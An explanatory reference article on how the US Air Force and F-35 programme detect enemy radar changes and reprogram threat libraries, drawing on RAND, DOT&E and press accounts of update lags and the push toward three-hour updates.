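# How Armed Forces Update Countermeasures Against Enemies Who Adapt

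## How a fixed tool is kept current against an enemy who changes

Armed forces protect their aircraft, vehicles and soldiers with many single-purpose devices. A radar warning receiver shows a pilot which radars are pointing at the aircraft, and a bomb jammer blocks the radio signal that would set off a roadside charge. Engineers design these devices around what they know of the enemy at the time, but the enemy then changes. Military staffs have therefore developed a routine for noticing the change, working out how it affects the device, and fielding a corrected version. Much of this work, which the US Air Force calls reprogramming, belongs to electronic warfare, the fight over the use of radio, radar and other signals.

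An American fighter wing met this problem in Europe in 2022. Twelve of its F-35s arrived in Germany eight days before Russia invaded Ukraine. Until early May they recorded the signals of air defences in Ukraine and in Kaliningrad, the Russian province between Lithuania and Poland, without crossing the border. In Defense News' *The US Air Force sent F-35s to defend NATO* (2023), the wing's commander, Colonel Craig Andrle, described a site that he knew held an SA-20, a surface-to-air missile system of the Russian S-300 family. Intelligence reports agreed, but the F-35 did not identify the system and only flagged it as something unexplained. Andrle said it was potentially running in a war reserve mode, which its owners keep unused in peacetime so that nobody can record it. Troops updated the data and loaded it back into the jet, and from then on NATO aircraft could identify and locate the system.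 Defense News does not report how long the update took.

The failure follows from how such equipment identifies radars. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organization RAND for the US Air Force, compares the method to a memory game. The receiver scans the known radar bands and reduces each burst of power to a set of numbers, such as its average frequency, how often the pulses repeat and how long each one lasts. It then compares these numbers with a library of known radars, which analysts have assembled from earlier encounters. A clear match identifies the radar, while a partial match or none only produces a record for somebody to study later. Operators once looked up the numbers in tables by hand. Today the library is a loadable file called the mission data file, and a modern receiver may record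 hundreds of parameters where early ones recorded a handful. But the receiver still relies on matching, so it cannot identify a radar whose signal is not in the file, however strong that signal is.

A receiver of this kind is a fixed tool, meaning a device or program that does one task and changes its behaviour only in ways its designers and updaters put in. Its mission data file may change many times in an aircraft's life, but people make every change. These people and their institutions form the adaptation organization, which watches the enemy, changes the tool and gets the change into use. In the US Air Force, it includes signals analysts, engineers at several reprogramming centres, staff officers who approve changes, and the maintenance crews who load them. Whether the receiver copes with a clever enemy depends on all of them at least as much as on the equipment in the aircraft.

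People who design defences for AI systems are interested in this arrangement because some of their tools, such as a filter that screens requests to a chatbot, are also fixed and must be updated by people when attackers find a way past them. Decades of military practice provide some evidence of how well such updating works against opponents who keep adapting.

### The four steps

The work follows a four-step cycle: detect the threat's emissions, analyse their impact, reprogram the mission data files, and field the changes. Aronson (2023) summarises the cycle in one sentence in *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming*, an article from the Air Force wing that now does much of this work. *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (Department of the Air Force, 2021), the manual that governs the process, covers the same steps at much greater length.

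The update cycle starts when someone notices a new or changed signal. Analysts compare intercepted signals with a database of known emitters and flag any whose parameters fall outside the expected limits. They can also run an intercepted signal through a software model of the aircraft's equipment to see whether the equipment would get it wrong. A pilot whose receiver misnamed a radar can also start the cycle by reporting the error after landing. All of these methods depend on someone having picked up the signal. Vedula and colleagues count collection among the least predictable stages because it needs the right sensor in the right place when the enemy transmits.

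The second step is to judge the effect. An odd reading may be a real mode of the enemy's radar or may be insignificant. The reprogramming centre can ask intelligence analysts to check, but under the manual it starts work without waiting for their reply. Meanwhile, engineers test how the change affects the receiver. The Department of the Air Force allows several responses at this point: take no action, change tactics, reprogram the data or the code, modify the hardware, or buy new hardware. Taking no action can be reasonable because a receiver whose library is slightly inaccurate may still give the pilot the right warning.

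Changing the tool may mean editing only a few numbers, but it involves a good deal of testing. Besides names, the mission data file can hold responses, such as which jamming to use or when to release decoys, so a bad entry could make the aircraft do the wrong thing against a radar it used to handle well. After testing, the centre sends the file out over secure links, a higher command authorises its use, and the flying units load it onto each aircraft. Each type of aircraft needs its own version.

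The adaptation lag is the time between the enemy's change and the point when the units exposed to it have a working answer. It covers all four steps, including the time before anyone notices the change. Official figures often cover less. The US Air Force's deadlines, for example, start only after someone has validated the need for a change, so a centre can meet its deadline even if aircrews have been flying with a blind spot for months.

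### Changes that new data can answer, and changes that it cannot

How long an answer takes depends heavily on what kind of change the enemy has made. The receiver's software has two layers. The mission data file holds threat-specific data, and the operational flight program is the onboard code that uses the file and does the receiving, identifying and jamming. Under the Department of the Air Force's definitions, the flight program contains no threat-specific data, and operational commands can change mission data but not the flight program. If a known radar moves to a new frequency that the receiver already covers, programmers enter the new value and the code runs as before. This is a change within the tool's design, meaning that new data or settings can answer it. The SA-20 case looks like one, since troops dealt with it by reloading data.

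If the new signal differs from others only in a property that the receiver does not measure, the table has no column for that property. Vedula and colleagues write that a mission data file cannot express threats or responses outside the domain it was designed for, and the same limit applies to the code that reads it. Such a change calls for new code, new hardware or a different tool. Their leading example is the software-defined radar, which can generate waveforms that no one has seen before and shift rapidly between them, so adding more known signals to the library does little against it.

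Three decades ago, the Air Force drew much the same line in deciding who could authorise changes. Under its *Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (1994), an operational command could itself authorise "user" changes, which covered tactics, equipment settings, employment procedures and mission data. Improvements to hardware and software were "logistics" changes, and new acquisitions were "system" changes; both went to Air Force Materiel Command, which buys and modifies equipment. When an enemy does something the equipment was not designed to counter, the engineering problem is therefore harder and also passes to a different organization with its own programme of work.

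In practice, the distinction between mission data and code is not strict. Programmers told Vedula and colleagues that they sometimes put workarounds into the mission data to make the system respond properly until the slower code update arrives. A workaround stops working once the threats have changed too much, and it can conflict with the next version of the code. In the 1960s, data changes were much faster than code changes because engineers had to burn software physically into memory chips. Modern methods of delivering code have made the distinction less firm, although they are still uncommon in weapon systems.

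An enemy can also use substitution, which means switching from a method the defender has countered to one the countermeasure does not affect. A bomb-maker whose radio triggers fail near jammers can run a wire to the charge or bury a pressure plate. An air defence crew can hold back its radar-guided missiles and fire heat-seeking ones, leaving the radar warning receiver with no signal to detect. Updating the jammer or the library does not help, because neither is faulty.

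Substitution usually calls for a different tool, so it overlaps with changes outside the design. It matters separately in judging the contest because the countermeasure still blocks the old method for as long as the defender keeps it in service. The switch may also put the enemy at a disadvantage. For example, a man who sets off a bomb by wire has to stay near it, where soldiers can find him. How much the defender gains depends on how much harm the new method does compared with the old one.

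### A yardstick for lag

A little arithmetic shows why the same organization can look competent against one enemy and hopeless against another. The yardstick here is this reference's own illustration and does not come from military practice. Suppose that the enemy changes every T days, that each change completely defeats the current version of the tool, and that a working answer takes L days. After each change the units go L days without an answer and are then covered until the next one. The share of time without an answer is

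- L/T, when L is less than T;
- 1, when L is at least T, because the enemy has moved on by the time each answer arrives.

An organization that needs 90 days to get an answer to its units leaves them without one about 12% of the time against an enemy who changes every two years (T = 730). Many commanders could accept that. But if the enemy changes every fortnight (T = 14), the organization is always behind, because the enemy makes six more changes before the answer to the first reaches the units. An organization that needs three hours would leave its units exposed to that enemy less than 1% of the time.

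Shortening the lag does not always reduce exposure. If the first organization cuts its lag from 90 days to 30, its exposure to the slow enemy falls from 12% to 4%, but its exposure to the enemy that changes every 14 days stays at 100% until the lag drops below 14 days.

All this is crude, partly because it treats protection as all or nothing. A unit waiting for an update usually has some protection, since the rest of its library still works. In 1994 the Air Force also expected staffs to fill the gap by warning aircrews of the lost capability, trying new tactics, avoiding the threatened area if feasible, and sending the attack to other targets. The original target may survive, but these measures can keep aircraft from being shot down in the meantime.

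The yardstick also assumes that changes come at regular intervals, but war reserve modes do not. An enemy who saves his changes for the first night of a war has a very long T in peacetime, so the ratio looks most reassuring just before a large part of the library fails at once. The Air Force assigned its intelligence centre to predict such modes. If a prediction is correct and crews load the answer before the mode appears, the lag is zero. A reserve mode also loses much of its value to the enemy once the other side has recorded it. If Andrle guessed right about the SA-20, its operators revealed one in 2022.

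The ratio does not account for substitution. L may be short and T long for radio-triggered bombs in a year when most bombs use wires instead. The ratio also leaves out the effort each side must make. A radar's operators may only need to change a setting, while the defender has to prepare, test and load an update for every type of aircraft that might meet that radar. At other times the change is harder on the enemy, who gives up a reliable method for a clumsier one.

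### What "keeping pace" can mean

Writers on this subject often say that a force does or does not keep pace with its enemy, but they don't all mean the same thing. Vedula and colleagues mean speed. They think a year or more can be enough for simple systems that change slowly, but that tracking an adaptive radar in combat requires new information within minutes at most. Captain Philip Liotta, a flight commander in an electronic warfare squadron, also has speed in mind when he tells Aronson of a modern adversary "that challenges our reprogramming timelines". In this sense, a force keeps pace if its lag is short compared with the interval between enemy changes.

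In 1994 the Air Force justified this work more bluntly, saying that it reduces aircraft attrition. If losses are the test, a short lag is only a way to limit them, and commanders may disagree about what counts as keeping pace. One may be satisfied if losses hold steady while the enemy tries harder, while another may insist that they fall. Suppose that insurgents kill 20 soldiers in 100 attacks one year and 20 in 200 attacks the next. Each attack is half as deadly on average, which suggests that the defence is improving, but the army has lost as many soldiers as before.

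These measures can disagree. A jammer team may answer every new radio trigger within days while deaths rise because the enemy has switched to bombs triggered by wire. Deaths may also fall even when updates are slow, because the army has bought heavier vehicles or stopped using certain roads, or because the enemy has run short of explosives. The second case is more misleading because it is natural to credit the updates for the improvement. To separate the causes, analysts need to compare the number of attacks by method, and the harm per attack, with the dates on which units received the updates.

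## The US Air Force's threat libraries and the months it takes to change them

For decades, the US Air Force has had a standing process for changing the threat libraries of its fighters, bombers, tankers, transports and reconnaissance aircraft, called electronic (now electromagnetic) warfare integrated reprogramming, or EWIR. The rules for EWIR are public, and RAND interviewed many of the people who do the work, so outsiders can see fairly well where the time goes.

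### Matching a signal to the library

Library matching works well for radars whose hardware fixes their signals. Britain's Chain Home, which Vedula and colleagues describe as the first operational military radar, dates from 1938. Its steel towers sent 25 pulses a second, each lasting 20 microseconds, at frequencies between 20 and 30 megahertz. Anyone who measured those three properties could recognise the radar, and its owners could not easily change them. Until components became small enough, changing the waveform of later radars still meant swapping their circuit boards.

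A warning receiver measures a radar signal's frequency, pulse length and pulse rate and encodes them in a short digital record called a pulse descriptor word, which software then compares with the entries in the library. Measurements are never exact and some radars vary their own values, so an entry often has to give a range. If an entry covers 900 to 1,100 pulses a second, a radar running at 1,000 matches it, but the same radar no longer matches once its crew resets it to 1,300. Programmers could widen the range to 1,500, but the entry might then include a harmless radar that runs at 1,400, and pilots would get false warnings.

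Harmless signals therefore need entries too. The Department of the Air Force sorts its data by colour: red for hostile systems, blue for American military ones, grey for other friendly or neutral forces and white for civilian equipment. The same design can have more than one colour. If the United States sells a radar to a friendly country that later turns hostile, the radar is both blue and red, and the two versions will probably be configured differently.

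The separate data file goes back to the mid-1960s, and computers gradually took over the searching that operators had done in printed tables. From the 1970s, radar engineers designed digital encoding schemes that let several systems share the same frequencies, and analysts needed dozens of extra parameters to describe such signals. Engineers also learned to focus a radar's power more tightly, so an aircraft outside the main beam had less stray signal to detect. Intelligence agencies responded with more sophisticated technical analysis. Vedula and colleagues see this as an arms race that made matching much more complicated without changing its basis.

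Some enemy changes were beyond what the equipment was designed to handle. The usual early example is from the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria used the SA-6, a mobile Soviet missile system that Israeli pilots had not faced before. By the common account, its guidance signal was a continuous wave, while engineers had designed Israel's warning receivers for pulsed radars. If so, adding a row to a receiver's table would not have helped, because a receiver that identifies radars by pulse rate and pulse length has nothing to measure in a signal without pulses. Accounts differ in the details, and Israel also lost aircraft to guns and other missiles, so the episode is better evidence that such changes happen than of how many aircraft Israel lost because of this one.

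### From an intercepted signal to a loaded file

Vedula and colleagues break EWIR into eight steps, of which the first four are general intelligence work:

1. Collection: an aircraft or other sensor records the signal.
2. Processing: equipment on board converts the recording into a usable format and picks out the signals it knows.
3. Analysis: people, with the help of software, sort through whatever the equipment failed to identify or identified wrongly.
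4. Dissemination and archiving: staff put the results into databases that others can reach.
5. Intelligence pull: reprogramming specialists extract what they need from those databases and build a model of the radar.
6. Software change: programmers turn the model into new mission data or new code.
7. Testing: engineers try the change in simulation, in the laboratory and sometimes in flight.
8. Loading: maintenance crews put the new version on each aircraft.

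The early steps need little human help when a radar is familiar, transmits often, and makes no attempt to hide. A radar that rarely transmits causes delay from the start because the automatic tools are less likely to catch it and analysts have to study the signal themselves. Somebody may also have to decide whether to send a sensor back to collect more of the signal.

The intelligence pull is a separate step because a receiver can't directly use a general description of a radar. Each type of receiver works from its own set of parameters, so a description that is complete enough for one aircraft may lack values that another needs. For the same reason, the specialists can't solve the problem once and copy the answer to the whole fleet.

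The next step depends on whether the fix requires a change to data or to code. Under an arrangement the Department of the Air Force set out in 2021, a group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida wrote mission data for most combat aircraft, and an office at Robins Air Force Base in Georgia wrote the flight programs for most fighters, bombers, transports and special operations aircraft. If the Eglin group found that a problem affected the code, it had to pass the request on. A change to mission data alone does not count as a modification of the aircraft, but new code needs a formal technical order, and engineers must check its security and certify that the aircraft remains safe to fly.

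Loading the software is still partly manual. Maintainers remove equipment that could start a fire, load the software and put the equipment back, which takes a few hours. Units also have to fetch the file themselves. They receive a generic notice and must judge whether the update applies to their aircraft and region, which depends on their experience and on whether they can access the right network that day.

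### PACER WARE, SERENE BYTE and the official deadlines

The Air Force uses the code name PACER WARE for a real change and SERENE BYTE for an exercise. In both, flying units receive a series of messages. A system impact message, which may be a unit's first notice of the problem, describes how the threat has changed, what the equipment will get wrong and which tactics to use in the meantime. A reprogramming impact message explains the correction and the effect of loading it or leaving it out, and a maintenance instruction message gives the loading procedure. An implementation message from higher headquarters authorises the unit to load the software but does not order it to, and a commander makes the final decision on what to load. The unit then reports back with a unit loading message.

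The requester assigns one of three priorities:

- *Emergency*, for cases such as a threat that the equipment cannot counter when the situation calls for immediate action. The reprogramming centre works around the clock and drops everything else. Its goal is to release the change within 24 hours of validation, depending on complexity.
- *Urgent*, for less dangerous deficiencies that still need prompt action. The centre works normal hours, and the goal is for units to have the change within 72 hours of validation, although the command and the centre can negotiate a different timetable.
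- *Routine*, for minor errors when the equipment will probably still respond correctly. These wait for the next scheduled update, which comes about every 18 months for both mission data and flight programs.

In an emergency, the centre sends out new mission data before testing whether it works properly with maintainers' ground equipment. The Air Force accepts some risk of confusion on the flight line in exchange for speed.

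The official goals have become more ambitious. In 1994 the Air Force gave its centres ten days to complete an urgent change, and its approved delivery methods included couriers and the US mail. However, published goals do not show how often anyone meets them, and the strictest ones apply only to the last part of the job. The 442d Fighter Wing's *Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming Procedures* (2022) cover a warning receiver, a jamming pod, a decoy dispenser and a countermeasures set. The wing aims to reprogram the first of these devices within two hours of local approval. The 8th Fighter Wing has a similar two-hour goal for its first aircraft, taken from a 2007 inspection standard.

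Before either clock starts, other people have found the signal, written the change and tested it. The 442d Fighter Wing also warns its staff that the interval between messages can be a few hours in an exercise but several months in a routine real-world software upgrade. Large exercises normally cover the whole process, but any level of the organization can start a smaller one to practise only part of it. A fast result in a small exercise may therefore show only that a wing can load a file quickly.

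### RAND's estimates for each step

Vedula and colleagues provide the fullest public account of how long the whole process takes. They finished their draft in September 2021 and published in 2023. For each step, they asked specialists who did the work to define a best, average and worst case and estimate how long each would take. The best case was an emergency update limited to mission data for a single radar or jammer. The average case reflected ordinary working experience. The worst case was usually low-priority work with several hold-ups, such as a broken computer, a lost network connection or the absence of a key person.

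| Step | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection, for one signal | 1 day | Days to months | Years |
| Processing, for one signal | Seconds | Seconds | Minutes |
| Analysis, for one signal | Immediate if automatic, otherwise an hour | 1 to 4 days | 3 months |
| Dissemination and archiving, for one signal | Minutes | 4 hours | 3 days |
| Intelligence pull, for one emitter | Days | 1 month | 6 months, with new collection needed |
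| Change to mission data | Within 1 week | 6 months | The intelligence is never found |
| Change to flight program, F-16 | 6 months | 12 months | 3 years |
| Testing, F-16, for one update | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Loading, for one update | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or no update at all |

These figures are experts' estimates. RAND did not time or simulate the process, because it was looking for problems that ran through the whole system and did not need a precise baseline. The experts may have remembered their most frustrating jobs best, or may have described their own offices too favorably, and readers cannot tell which from the table. The estimates are more useful for distinguishing hours from months than for distinguishing five months from seven.

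Adding up a column works tolerably well for F-16 code. Twelve months of programming and twelve of testing make two years, close to RAND's statement that a typical flight program update can take nearly two years. The sum would be badly wrong for an emergency change to mission data. Such a change usually starts late in the process, after others have done the intelligence work, so adding the earlier rows would count work that nobody had to repeat. The months in the testing row also appear to describe code, since Vedula and colleagues say elsewhere that testing and certifying mission data takes hours. The units also differ, because a single update may cover many emitters and each emitter may require many recorded signals.

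Overall, the interviewees judged that a non-routine mission data update for one known threat takes weeks or months even in the best case, far longer than the 24-hour emergency goal. Part of the gap arises because the clocks start at different points, and the official one runs only from validation to release. But even the best-case estimate for the programming step alone, within a week, is looser than the goal. The centres may sometimes complete a simple change in 24 hours, but there is no reason in RAND's interviews to treat that as typical.

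In the table, mission data updates take from a week to six months, partly because emergencies get the scarce people and computers first. Vedula and colleagues add that updates tend to be quick when the Air Force already holds data on the threat from another region, or when an engineering fault has made the receiver misidentify a radar that analysts know well. In both cases the hardest part of the work is already done, so the one-week figure does not apply to a radar that nobody has studied.

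### Why the work takes months

Much of the delay is time spent waiting. Interviewees thought there were too few specialists, and those who learn the work often move to another post or leave the service. The computers that simulate new threats are also scarce and rather slow. Some intelligence updates take months or longer to appear in the main EWIR database, although staff can process the few most important ones very quickly. Teams that support different aircraft compete for the same resources.

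This makes it hard to speed up the process one step at a time. If the Air Force collected signals faster, they would pile up waiting for analysts to characterise them. Several experts thought basic automation could make the process up to ten times faster, so a part that now takes months might take days. The whole process would still take longer than minutes, because safety procedures, missing data and staff shortages would remain.

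In wartime, the missing data may be the hardest problem. Dedicated reconnaissance aircraft are few and cannot fly close to dangerous air defences, so they are badly placed to record how an enemy's radars behave in combat. Fighters do fly close, but some cannot record or store what their receivers pick up. For others, the manufacturer controls the data under its contract, or secrecy rules keep the recordings from the people who could use them. The aircraft most likely to encounter a reserve mode may therefore return without a usable record of it.

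Code is also slow to change because, on many aircraft, engineers cannot test and install one piece of the flight software separately from the rest. Correcting a single function means repeating security checks, safety certification and tests of the whole aircraft. The parts may also come from different companies, each with its own proprietary software. If a test flight shows that two parts do not work well together, their makers have to coordinate a correction and test again.

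### Stopgap entries

Because of these delays, programmers put workarounds into the mission data. For example, if the code cannot measure the one property that distinguishes a new missile radar from an older, less dangerous one, programmers might assign the more serious warning to both. Pilots would then get the right warning about the new radar, but also needless alarms about the old one, until better code arrived.

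Such a workaround makes sense for a pilot who has to fly next week, but engineers later have to check every new flight program against all the accumulated workarounds. Vedula and colleagues report that the workarounds eventually make the software inflexible and compromise its performance. The better code may also take a long time to arrive, because the Air Force usually prioritizes bug fixes over new capabilities, and a new capability can take several rounds of updates to complete.

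Stopgaps also make update times harder to interpret. When a threat changes in a way the equipment was not designed to handle, the records can show a fairly quick update to mission data even though the equipment still lacks what it needs to deal with the threat. Judging EWIR by the number or speed of its updates would therefore count a partial fix as a complete one.

### The speeds that RAND thought necessary

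Whether months are too long depends on the enemy and on what the Air Force is doing at the time. Vedula and colleagues set the extremes at a year or more for simple radars in peacetime and minutes for adaptive ones in combat. Two other cases fall in between. In peacetime, preparing for high-priority systems that can alter their waveforms should take weeks to months. Once crews are hunting or avoiding particular radars in a conflict, even a less capable enemy requires updates within hours or days.

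By these requirements, the average mission data change, at six months, is fast enough only for the slow threats. A one-week emergency change would be fast enough to prepare for an advanced radar, but possibly a little late for a weak enemy in wartime. The only steps in the table that can take minutes or less are processing, analysis and archiving, which all come before the reprogramming specialists start work. RAND also considered what crews could do without reprogramming. Sharing intelligence and coordinating an attack by other means might take a few dozen minutes, so RAND argues that faster reprogramming should aim to take less time than that.

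The requirement to update within minutes is partly a forecast. Vedula and colleagues derived the required speeds from interviews, doctrine and invented scenarios, and they write that threats can adapt in seconds to minutes "or soon could". They present no record of radars adapting that fast in battle. Their sponsor, Air Combat Command, had asked how new technology could speed up EWIR, so the study was likely to focus on the cases where the existing process looks worst. Still, the technical argument behind the forecast is strong and does not depend on the exact number of minutes.

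Matching a signal to a known radar works when each radar can produce only a few signals, because analysts can then record them all. In a software-defined radar, a program sets the waveform rather than the hardware. The radar still has to detect and track aircraft, which limits the waveforms its operators can use, but they have far more options than analysts can list in advance.

Other techniques interfere with matching at different stages. Some radars spread their energy over a very wide band or over longer transmissions that resemble noise. This lowers their peak power so much that an ordinary receiver may not detect them, leaving no signal to compare with the library. Others use the kinds of digital modulation found in commercial communications. A receiver may detect such a signal but fail to distinguish it from civilian traffic, which is growing in the same frequencies.

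Faster data updates do not solve these problems, because a mission data file can only work within its original design. It can hold a new frequency, a wider range or a different choice from the code's existing responses, but it cannot supply a general rule, such as treating any signal that follows the aircraft as hostile, unless programmers wrote the code to apply one. Vedula and colleagues favour machine learning on the aircraft itself for such threats, while keeping a form of the present process for threats that change slowly.

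### Decades of keeping up, and the evidence since 2021

Vedula and colleagues at RAND write that generating and periodically updating lookup tables kept pace with threats as radars grew more complex. They believe that until recent years the Air Force could take months to update flight programs without harming operations. Most radar and jammer characteristics changed slowly over several decades, usually within a recognisable range.

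Comparing the lag with the interval between enemy changes, as before, shows how a slow process could manage this. If the intelligence pull takes its average of one month and the mission data change takes six, the lag is seven months, not counting the time before anyone noticed the new signal. Crews facing a radar that changed once in ten years would lack a current answer for 7 months in 120, or about 6% of the time, but if the radar changed every six months, they would never have one. This suggests that the Air Force kept up mainly because its opponents' equipment changed slowly, and that the same organization, working just as well, could fail against an enemy that changed faster.

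RAND assessed the speed of the process but gave no figures on aircraft losses or on how often receivers misidentified radars in combat. Its verdict may well be right, but the 1973 war showed that a long quiet period can end in a week of heavy losses. A process can also seem to keep pace because nobody has tested it recently against an enemy with good radars.

There is little public evidence of change since RAND's interviews, but one part of the process can clearly go faster. *The Evolution of AWACS Capabilities to Contribute to Joint Electronic Warfare* (Henley, 2022) describes a test in which an E-3G radar aircraft over Texas sent recorded signals to Eglin by satellite and received a new emitter database while still in the air. This removes the wait for the aircraft to land before the recordings can be sent and before the new database can be loaded. However, the E-3G was a favourable case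 because its system mainly informs the crew about the signals around them. Most airborne electronic warfare systems protect the aircraft, and an error in those could trigger the wrong defence.

The boldest claim, from an exercise in early 2024, is that the wing responsible for most of this work can now update more than 30 systems within three hours, according to Breaking Defense's *Rapid Raven*. The wing traditionally updated them every quarter. In 2022, the 442d Fighter Wing warned of several months between messages for a routine upgrade. The two accounts could both be true, since a wing can rush an emergency change to its data while ordinary upgrades wait.

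In April 2025 the Air Force reactivated the 23d Electronic Warfare Squadron at Eglin to work on mission data for command, reconnaissance and rescue aircraft and for expendable countermeasures. DefenseScoop's *Air Force activates new electronic warfare squadron* (2025) reports that one of the squadron's aims is greater speed. Adding programmers should shorten the queues that RAND's interviewees described, if the analysts who work before them and the test engineers who work after them can keep up.

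## The F-35 and the attempt to update within hours

In an older fighter, the threat library mainly serves the warning receiver and the jammers and decoys that work with it. The F-35 uses its mission data for much more. The aviation forum thread *This really is a turkey isn't it?* quotes an explanation by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office judges weapons independently of the people who buy them. The data determine what the aircraft's sensors search for. The aircraft also uses them to identify what the sensors detect, friendly or hostile, and to work out which detections belong together.

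The F-35 then combines the results into one picture for the pilot. A bad entry can therefore send the sensors looking in the wrong place or mislabel a radar they have found, as well as cause a false warning. If an entry is missing, the aircraft can still detect the radar. Over eastern Europe in 2022, the F-35 flagged the SA-20 site to the pilot as something unexplained but did not identify it.

### Writing and testing the files

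The US Reprogramming Laboratory at Eglin writes mission data for the F-35s of all the American services. The 513th Electronic Warfare Squadron leads the work with Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps staff, civilians and contractors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*. Australian and British squadrons on the same base do similar work for allied aircraft. The laboratory combines the files for each sensor into a package called a mission data load, which maintainers put on the aircraft.

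An Air Force test unit, with some Navy staff, tests the loads in the laboratory and in flight. In the laboratory, signal generators imitate radars so that engineers can check whether the F-35's equipment identifies them. A realistic test needs a lot of generator capacity because an aircraft near a modern air defence network may receive many signals at once.

For years the laboratory lacked adequate tools and equipment. In its report for 2016, DOT&E warned that tested loads for Block 3F, the software version that completed the F-35's original development, would come too late for the planned operational tests and aircraft deliveries. A year later, DOT&E reported that the laboratory's software tools were cumbersome and its hardware was outdated or incomplete, and expected the first fully verified Block 3F load to take 12 to 15 months. The laboratory did produce working loads, but DOT&E found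 in 2018 and again in 2019 that the laboratory still could not test them fully under stressing conditions.

The situation was worse in 2020. DOT&E reported that the F-35 program office had cut funding for flight tests of new loads, leaving only the laboratory tests that DOT&E considered inadequate. The program was also trying to release new flight software every six months. Mission data usually took longer than the schedule allowed, so testers flew the new code before the matching data was ready. Units then received the final combination of software and data with little or no testing, and significant problems were discovered afterwards.

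The 12 to 15 months were for producing a complete load for a new version of the code. Adding one radar to an existing load is a much smaller job, and Aviation Week's *Rapid Electronic Warfare Update System Set For F-35 Test* reports that it usually takes days or weeks after detection. But weak test equipment affects small jobs too, because the laboratory must either spend longer on checks or release a file it knows less about.

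New code has become even harder to obtain. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, its report for fiscal year 2025, states that version 30R08 of the flight software had still not reached the field more than 45 months after its first test flight. The developers had planned three test versions but needed at least 13, and many of the faults were in functions that had worked before. A larger upgrade, called Block 4, includes new electronic warfare capabilities. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, puts the completion of a reduced version of Block 4 at 2031 at the earliest, five years later than originally planned.

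These delays limit what faster mission data can achieve. If the F-35's current software cannot handle a new radar, pilots may wait years for a proper response, however quickly the laboratory works.

Relying on a single laboratory also creates a security risk, because an intruder who delayed or altered its files could affect every American F-35. In fiscal year 2024 testers began two assessments of the laboratory's cyber defences, one in cooperation with its staff and one simulating an attack, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*.

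### Three hours, and when the clock starts

The Air Force created the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing in 2021, after a Pentagon strategy document pointed to major deficiencies in electronic warfare. The wing is headquartered at Eglin, includes the squadron that leads the F-35 laboratory, and reprograms more than 70 systems of very different ages. In September 2023 its commander, Colonel Joshua Koslov, told reporters that the quarterly updates the Air Force had given the F-15 and the B-52 were not good enough. Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023) reports that his "moonshot" was to send out an update within three hours of a pilot detecting a new threat anywhere in the world.

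Accounts of the old pace vary. Koslov's successor, Colonel Larry Fenner, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that updates had come perhaps once or twice a year, and the official routine schedule allows about 18 months. Three hours would be much faster than any of these.

Within the three hours, the following has to happen:

1. The front-line unit sends its recordings to Eglin.
2. Analysts, helped by AI software, work out what is new in them.
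3. Specialists decide how to retune existing equipment against the threat.
4. Programmers write new mission data files, in a different format for each kind of aircraft.
5. The wing sends the files to units around the world.

Maintainers still have to load the files after that, which can take a few more hours.

Koslov thought the plan would fail at the first step, getting the recordings away from the front. He expected terabytes of data and, according to Breaking Defense, knew of no way to send that much back from front-line units quickly enough. Sending one terabyte in three hours takes a steady connection of about 740 megabits a second and leaves no time for anything else. Sending it in one hour would take about 2.2 gigabits a second. Koslov expected F-35s to be spread across the Pacific in a war with China, perhaps on isolated islands, and the enemy would be trying to jam or destroy their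 communications.

The Air Force has too few programmers, so he did not want to station them on those islands. Software on the aircraft could instead sort the recordings and send back only the unfamiliar signals. Looser secrecy rules would also help. Colonel Gary Brock of Army Cyber Command told a June 2024 webinar, which Breaking Defense covered, that staff spend "an inordinate amount of time" moving data between systems at different classification levels.

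Koslov wanted the deadline only for what he called a "monster threat", such as a mode that China had kept hidden until the first night of a war, so that crews would have an answer before the second night. An update that took eight hours might be almost as useful as one that took three, if crews had loaded it by the next evening.

Other opponents may adapt fast enough to require the shorter update time. At the same webinar, Brigadier General Ed Barker, who managed the Army's electronic warfare equipment programs, said changes in enemy methods were forcing his people to "iterate every 24 hours". Against an enemy who changes daily, a three-hour lag would leave units without a current countermeasure for an eighth of the time, and quarterly updates would never catch up.

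Koslov also said in that webinar, citing the Rapid Raven exercise, that more than half of the wing's systems already met the deadline. He did not name those systems, so the claim may not cover the F-35. Breaking Defense counts the three hours from when the wing receives intelligence on the threat, whereas the original goal counted them from when a pilot detected it. If Breaking Defense is right, the exercise left out the transfer of recordings from the front, which Koslov had said nobody could yet do fast enough. *US Air Force says it’s on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates* (Losey, 2024) more cautiously describes the goal as "within reach".

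Fenner's description of the F-35 process in late 2024 suggests that it did not yet work that quickly from end to end. Aircraft still sent their recordings back after landing, and engineers then examined them to decide whether enough had changed to justify an update. He wanted software at the reprogramming centres to pick out unfamiliar signals, and hoped eventually to have it on the aircraft so that his staff could start work before the pilot landed. At a trade show for such equipment, he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he was "not sold yet" on what he had seen. His wing can recommend equipment but has no authority to buy it.

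A Navy press release of October 2024 credited the 513th Squadron with helping to halve the time needed to produce mission data for Marine Corps F-35s, and gave the saving as "days". If both figures refer to the same improvement, the remaining half also took days. That would be much less than the averages RAND collected in 2021, but still much longer than three hours.

### The update that nobody loaded

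Koslov's best evidence on the human side of the problem came from Red Flag, a large air combat exercise at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Breaking Defense reported his account, which he gave at an Air Force conference in September 2023. A unit flying an older type of fighter, which he declined to name, met a simulated threat that was missing from its mission data files and "lost" several aircraft. Intelligence staff on the ground collected the data and sent it to Eglin, where experts wrote a new file and returned it in time for the unit's next mission.

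The unit did not know the file had arrived, so its crews flew the next day with the old one and lost again. When they came back, the reprogramming staff told them about the update. They loaded it before the following mission and, Koslov said, did not suffer the same losses.

The experts finished the update between one mission and the next, but the pilots had to wait another mission to use it. Judged only by the wing's turnaround time, the second day would have been a success, even though the update could not protect crews until they were using it.

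Koslov blamed unfamiliarity with the process. The mistake is understandable because each unit has to work out for itself whether an update applies to it. If the reprogramming staff had been watching for the unit's loading message before the second mission, they could have noticed it was missing and telephoned the unit.

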